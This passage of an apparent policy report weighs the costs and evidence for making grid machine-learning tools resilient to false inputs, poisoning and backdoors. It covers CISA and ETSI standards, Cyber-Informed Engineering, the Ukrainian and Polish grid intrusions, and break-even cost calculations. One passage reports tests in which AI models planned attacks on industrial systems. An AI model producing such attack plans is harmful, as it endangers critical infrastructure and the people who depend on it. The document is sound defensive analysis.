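TS 104 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. CISA and its partners list it among the leading technical standards, along with ETSI documents on AI security and data supply chains. They also warn that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. A vendor that meets the baseline may have good general security, but this wouldn't show that power lines stay within their limits when readings are false. The specification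 isn't law, but a utility can bind a vendor to it by contract.

The US government's main contribution outside regulation is research. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a programme called AI-FORTS, which has three parts: defending energy systems against attackers who use AI, using AI for defence, and securing the AI itself. The third part supports hardening AI that operates, controls or defends energy systems. National laboratories, universities and utilities take part. The programme places no duties on vendors or utilities, though its methods could later become part of standards.

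### Which practices have measured support?

The joint guidance includes no measurements of how well its recommended practices work. The experiments described earlier support some of them, but nearly all of those experiments were simulations. The best evidence is for falling back to a simpler controller, which worked in Damare and colleagues' microgrid tests, but only when the readings were accurate. The mathematics of protected meters also supports using an independent measurement.

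Repeated testing in service also has some support, since Hoque and colleagues' detectors did worse on later data. That result doesn't show how often a utility should retest.

Human approval is less well supported by evidence than its place in the guidance might suggest. The small trials with TenneT's operators and with pilots give little reason to expect people to catch bad advice. The poisoning experiments don't show how much harm access controls or contract terms would prevent.

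The case for component lists, vendor notifications, named responsibilities and incident plans rests mainly on engineering judgment and experience with other software. The case for one-way links and signature checks is stronger. A working one-way link removes a path into the control network whatever the attacker does, and a signature check detects an altered file as long as the key and the checking software are secure. Vendor notifications are less dependable because they rely on the vendor's willingness to look for problems.

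Utilities could test several of these practices cheaply. They could time how long staff take to find every tool that contains a named software library, with and without component lists. They could load an altered model file on a test system to see whether the signature check stops it. They could also turn off the adviser during a simulator exercise and record how long the lines stay overloaded.

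## Is resilience from the start worth its cost?

The case for making resilience a design requirement depends on two claims. The first is that defences reduce the harm attacks do, which simulations support for some defences and some attacks. The second is that requiring those defences before anyone builds the tool works better than adding them afterwards. The two claims need separate evidence because a very effective defence might cost no more if a utility adds it three years later.

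No published study appears to compare building resilience into a grid tool from the start with adding it later. A fair test would give two teams the same task but require only one to design for resilience. The other would add defences after finishing its tool. The same attackers would then try to defeat both tools, and the researchers would compare the damage and the total costs.

### What a utility can add later

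The best-known experiment on protecting a grid controller supports adding resilience later as much as designing it in from the start. Pan and colleagues began training their agent under attack only once it could already run the simulated grid. A utility could require this sequence from the first day of a project, or it could order the extra training for an agent already in service.

Other measures are harder to add to a finished tool. The table is based on engineering judgement, since nobody seems to have measured these costs for grid AI.

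| Measure | What adding it later involves |
|---|---|
| Further training under attack | Access to the model, a simulator and a new round of tests |
| Detector of manipulated data | New software on existing data feeds |
| Independent meters | New equipment at substations and a separate communications link |
| Limits on the tool's authority | Changing procedures and staffing that have come to depend on the tool |
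| Fallback equipment | Space, wiring and operators who can still use it |
| Contract rights | Negotiating with a supplier the utility already depends on |

Limiting a tool's authority may take only a few lines of code, but it becomes expensive if the utility has already reduced its control-room staff or started running lines closer to their limits because the tool could react quickly.

Contract rights are more important than they appear in the table. A utility can't retrain a model if the supplier won't provide the weights or do the retraining itself, so even the cheapest measure added later may depend on a clause in the original contract.

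### Cyber-Informed Engineering

The fullest argument for building in resilience from the start comes from Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE), a US programme that asks engineers to design out the worst consequences of a cyberattack. Eggers, Anderson and colleagues write that Idaho National Laboratory developed the concept in 2015 because engineers usually left security until installation or operation, when it is often less effective and more expensive. The laboratory now leads the work under a 2022 national strategy, according to its *Cyber-Informed Engineering for Design and Operations*.

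Cyber-informed engineering (CIE) starts with the physical harm. For a topology adviser, engineers would first ask which line overloads or blackouts the utility can't accept, then look for ways to prevent them even if an intruder controls the software. They might install a flow-limiting device with no network connection, or leave out a remote command that nobody needs. Only then would they consider how to protect the model. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a related method that begins by identifying a utility's most essential processes.

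CIE has 12 principles, several of which match defences from earlier sections. "Engineered controls" covers physical limits, "design simplification" removes unnecessary features, and "planned resilience" prepares for operation during an attack. CIE wasn't written for machine learning, which is an advantage here because a physical limit works whether the bad command came from a misled model or a stolen password.

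There is little measured evidence of CIE's benefits. The laboratory asked MITRE to find a way to calculate them, and Rebori-Carretero, Graham and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Benefits Quantification* that no existing method suited every use the programme intended. Similar organisations with and without CIE are hard to find for comparison, and victims of attacks seldom publish detailed losses. The ideal case would be an organisation with good cost records of two similar attacks, one before it adopted CIE and one after.

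MITRE drafted a scale that scores how fully an organisation has adopted each principle, and compared the total to "armor class" in the game Dungeons & Dragons. A higher score shows that staff have followed more of the method, but not that an attack would do less damage.

The figures in favour of early spending come from other fields. Rebori-Carretero and colleagues cite a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a security company, in which security spending returned 21% during software development, 15% during implementation and 12% during testing. They also cite a healthcare study in which protecting electronic records cost about $1.6 million on average when organisations acted before an incident and $11.3 million when they acted after one. Organisations that had an incident may have started with worse systems, so timing may not explain the whole difference. MITRE's chart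 of rising costs over a system's life shows "anticipated" costs, not measured ones.

### Does fixing things late always cost more?

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it appeared. Their results did not support the belief, held by many software engineers, that a problem takes much more effort to fix the longer it remains in a system.

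Nearly every citation for the belief that defects cost far more to fix late in a project traces back to one 1981 book and related works, which used data from the 1970s. Later evidence was mixed. Industry experts at a workshop reported that fixes on large projects cost more than 100 times as much after delivery, but they did not supply the raw data. At a NASA centre, some non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

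All 171 projects in the study used the same development method, which may have kept late problems manageable. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that created the method. The study also covered software, where a late fix usually means editing code. It is good evidence that a utility can wait to add a detector, but it provides little evidence about installing meters in a working substation.

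Menzies and colleagues also describe a missile-defence project in which late fixes stayed fairly cheap, apparently because the team had dealt with the main architectural risks early. A grid project could do the same by first settling its sensors, the limits on the AI tool's authority and the fallback, and choosing the detector or training method later.

### Intruders have used passwords, not crafted inputs

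A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that defending against the threat is worth any money. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. That paper is about office and network security, but attacks on grids have followed the same pattern.

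Intruders caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 without having to mislead an AI model. In December 2015, intruders used stolen login details to enter the networks of three distribution companies, opened breakers remotely, and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, the Industroyer malware sent commands to breakers at a substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for about an hour.

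The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 also relied on ordinary weaknesses. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms. Every affected site had an internet-facing remote-access device that accepted logins without a second factor, and many controllers still had their default passwords. The intruders damaged the controllers by loading corrupted firmware or deleting files, which cut communication with the distribution operators but didn't interrupt generation.

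At a large heat and power plant, security software blocked malware that would have destroyed data. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how an intruder reached a smaller plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network and a controller with a default password. The intruder put the plant's industrial controllers into stop mode, which shut down a steam turbine. Operators recovered quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

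No attack on a grid's machine-learning model appears to have been publicly confirmed. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, reviews eight prominent "real-world" cases of attacks on machine learning. None involved a grid, and several were researchers' demonstrations. Still, attackers will deceive a model when that is the easiest way to get what they want. In one of the reviewed cases, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a Chinese government facial-recognition system and obtained $77 million.

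The lack of confirmed grid cases is only moderate evidence of safety. Few learned tools have had authority over a grid, so attackers have had few targets. A successful attack could also go unnoticed. The intruders at the Polish farms had reset the remote-access devices, so CERT Polska couldn't recover complete logs from any of them.

An attacker who gets in through a password can also go on to feed a tool false inputs. Someone who can replace the firmware in a wind farm's controller could presumably make the controller report false output instead of destroying it. In the actual attack, readings from about 30 sites disappeared on the same day, so a learned forecasting tool with no plan for missing data could have failed even though nobody had targeted it.

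### Why not just open the breakers?

An intruder who can reach breakers doesn't need to trick a controller into opening them. Raff and colleagues argue more generally that the security failures that make an attack on a model possible often make the attack unnecessary. They also consider a model less likely to be a target if it is for internal use and customers never interact with it, which is true of most grid tools.

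This objection is convincing when the attacker already controls the equipment that matters, but weaker when the tool can affect equipment that the attacker can't. The Polish intruders could have disrupted generation at the farms they entered, but CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 would not have made the national system unstable. If a regional controller relied on those farms' readings, false data from them might affect lines and substations that the intruders couldn't reach. An attacker who corrupts a weather feed may have no access to grid equipment.

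False inputs are also harder to notice than a breaker that opens without an order, so they would suit an attacker who wants to raise costs for months or prepare for a later attack.

It is hard to judge whether such attackers exist. Raff and colleagues consider governments especially at risk because hostile states can pursue many routes at once. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the December attacks to a group associated with Russia's security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group. Attackers with that much support would have the resources to study a grid tool, although default passwords were enough to carry out the attacks in Poland.

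### Would ordinary security be a better use of the money?

Every weakness that let the intruders into the Polish farms had a well-known fix, such as a second login factor or a new password. In a 19 August 2026 advisory about attacks on Siemens industrial controllers, US agencies recommended separating networks and monitoring their traffic. Hjelmvik has given the same advice since 2011 (*OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, Hjelmvik, 2026). A utility that hasn't taken these steps has little reason to start with adversarial training.

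AI-assisted intrusion strengthens this argument. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure (Sabin, 2026, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*). Around the same time, an attack reportedly led to a four-day shutdown of a British power plant, without affecting the country's wider supply. Experts told Sabin that AI mainly reduces the time and skill needed to exploit existing weaknesses.

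The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts. The strongest foreign model with openly available weights succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, and the strongest American one in 5.2%. The models received information about their targets and had to work out the steps, so the results show skill at planning. Carrying out a plan on a live network could be harder. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and better supporting software might have raised the scores.

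If AI makes break-ins easier, more attackers will gain the access they need to falsify a tool's inputs. AI might also help them design the false data, though the Frenos results don't cover that. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their ordinary security, and they recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

Many resilience measures, such as independent meters and fallbacks, also help with accidental faults. The objection about cost applies mainly to measures that help only against crafted inputs, such as adversarial training or formal verification.

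Robustness can also have a continuing cost in accuracy. Raff and colleagues give a simple formula for how much is worth losing. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from an attacker and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

z = A × p

With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. On a grid, attacks are probably far rarer, but each could cost much more than an ordinary error. If an error caused by an attack costs c times as much, the same assumptions give

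z = A × p × c / (1 − p + p × c)

If one input in 100,000 were attacked and the cost ratio were 1,000, a loss of 0.94 percentage points would be justified, almost the same as before. The formula favours the robust model because it assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model and never reduce the robust model's performance. Some of the simulated grid agents lost no ordinary performance when trained against attacks, and for a tool like that the only cost to weigh is that of the training itself.

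### When meeting the requirement isn't enough

A tool labeled "robust" may get more trust and less supervision than it should. In the Polish attacks, a security requirement left a gap. Distribution operators required communication between their systems and each farm's controller to pass through a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the operator's network. The wind farm where the attack on the smaller plant began met this requirement. But nobody had set a rule for the administrative interface of the router on that link, and the intruder used that interface to enter the private mobile network.

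The serial rule may still have protected the distribution operator's control system, since the route that CERT Polska reconstructed did not pass through that system. But the rule did not cover the route the intruder took to someone else's plant.

Some of the farms' Hitachi controllers could also check the digital signature on new firmware, but someone had to switch the feature on, and CERT Polska found it off on every device that had it. Even if it had been on, a flaw in the software could have let the intruders bypass it. Building in a defence early therefore achieves little unless someone turns it on and tests the installed system by attacking it.

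A requirement can reduce false confidence if it specifies which attacks it doesn't cover. For example, if a tool is required to withstand false readings from any two substations, control room operators know that false readings from three could make it fail.

### Leaving AI out of control

The simplest way to prevent a learned controller from doing harm is not to install one. This option deserves a fair comparison because conventional automation can be very good, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues showed with a competition controller that had no learned decision rule. If a utility can get nearly all the benefit from a program that engineers can inspect, the extra cost of securing a neural network is hard to justify.

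Conventional software would avoid an AI model's weaknesses, such as backdoors and sharp reactions to tiny changes in input. But false readings can mislead it too, so the utility would still need an independent meter and a limit on what the software could command.

If a fast learned tool can do something that conventional software can't, refusing it also has drawbacks, perhaps wasted solar power or more expensive generation. The utility could begin by using the tool only for advice. That keeps much of the benefit, provided operators don't come to accept every recommendation.

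### A worked comparison

Suppose a utility plans to use a topology adviser for ten years. Independent meters, a safety filter and a fallback would add €800,000 to the project. A successful attack through the tool would cost €20 million, and the defences would prevent 70% of that loss on average. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores interest. If q is the chance of such an attack in any one year, the expected saving is

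10 × q × 0.7 × €20 million = €140 million × q

| Yearly chance of an attack through the tool | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €0.14 million | −€0.66 million |
| 0.57% | €0.80 million | 0 |
| 1% | €1.40 million | €0.60 million |
| 5% | €7.00 million | €6.20 million |

The defences pay for themselves if such an attack is more likely than about once in 175 years. A utility can get a quote for the equipment, but the loss from an attack is harder to estimate, partly because, as researchers at Carnegie Mellon University warn, much work on grid attacks uses synthetic or outdated grid models that don't reflect how resilient real grids are. The annual probability of an attack, q, is by far the least certain number. With no confirmed attack to count, anyone could defend a figure of 0.1%, at which the defences don't pay for themselves, or 5%, at which they do.

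q is the chance of a serious intrusion multiplied by the fraction of intruders who work through the tool instead of operating equipment directly. If the chance of a serious intrusion is 5% a year, the defences break even when that fraction is about one in nine. No intruder in the Ukrainian and Polish attacks is known to have worked through such a tool. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, found that research is often "too generous with the attacker", assuming access to information that is seldom available. A utility should therefore be wary of estimating this fraction from attacks in academic research.

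Ordinary security would save more than the resilience measures on the same numbers. Suppose another €800,000, spent on login protection and network monitoring, halved the chance of a serious intrusion to 2.5% a year. If an intrusion costs €20 million whichever route the attacker takes, that saves €5 million over ten years. If one intruder in five uses the tool, q also falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the resilience measures would then save only €0.7 million, less than they cost.

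The result changes again if the meters and fallback also prevent accidental losses. If they avoided €50,000 a year in losses from faulty data, they would save another €0.5 million and be worth buying even with the ordinary security already in place. Many utilities could estimate these losses from their own records, so they are a better basis for a decision than a guess about attackers.

A utility could also wait and buy the defences only if attackers start targeting such tools. If there were a 20% chance of that happening, waiting would cost less on average unless the defences were more than five times as expensive to add later. Further training would probably stay below that threshold, but rebuilding a substation's communications might exceed it.

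This assumes that the warning comes from an attack on somebody else. If there is a 5% chance that the first sign is a successful attack on the utility's own tool, waiting adds an expected loss of 5% of €14 million, or €0.7 million. Adding the one-in-five chance of paying €800,000 later brings the expected cost of waiting to €0.86 million, slightly more than buying the defences at the start.

Even an attack on somebody else may not give a clear warning. At the smaller Polish plant, maintenance was under way, and staff first assumed that a contractor's engineers had caused the shutdown. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew of similar events, and confirming it took months. A bad recommendation from a machine-learning tool would be even easier to mistake for an ordinary error.
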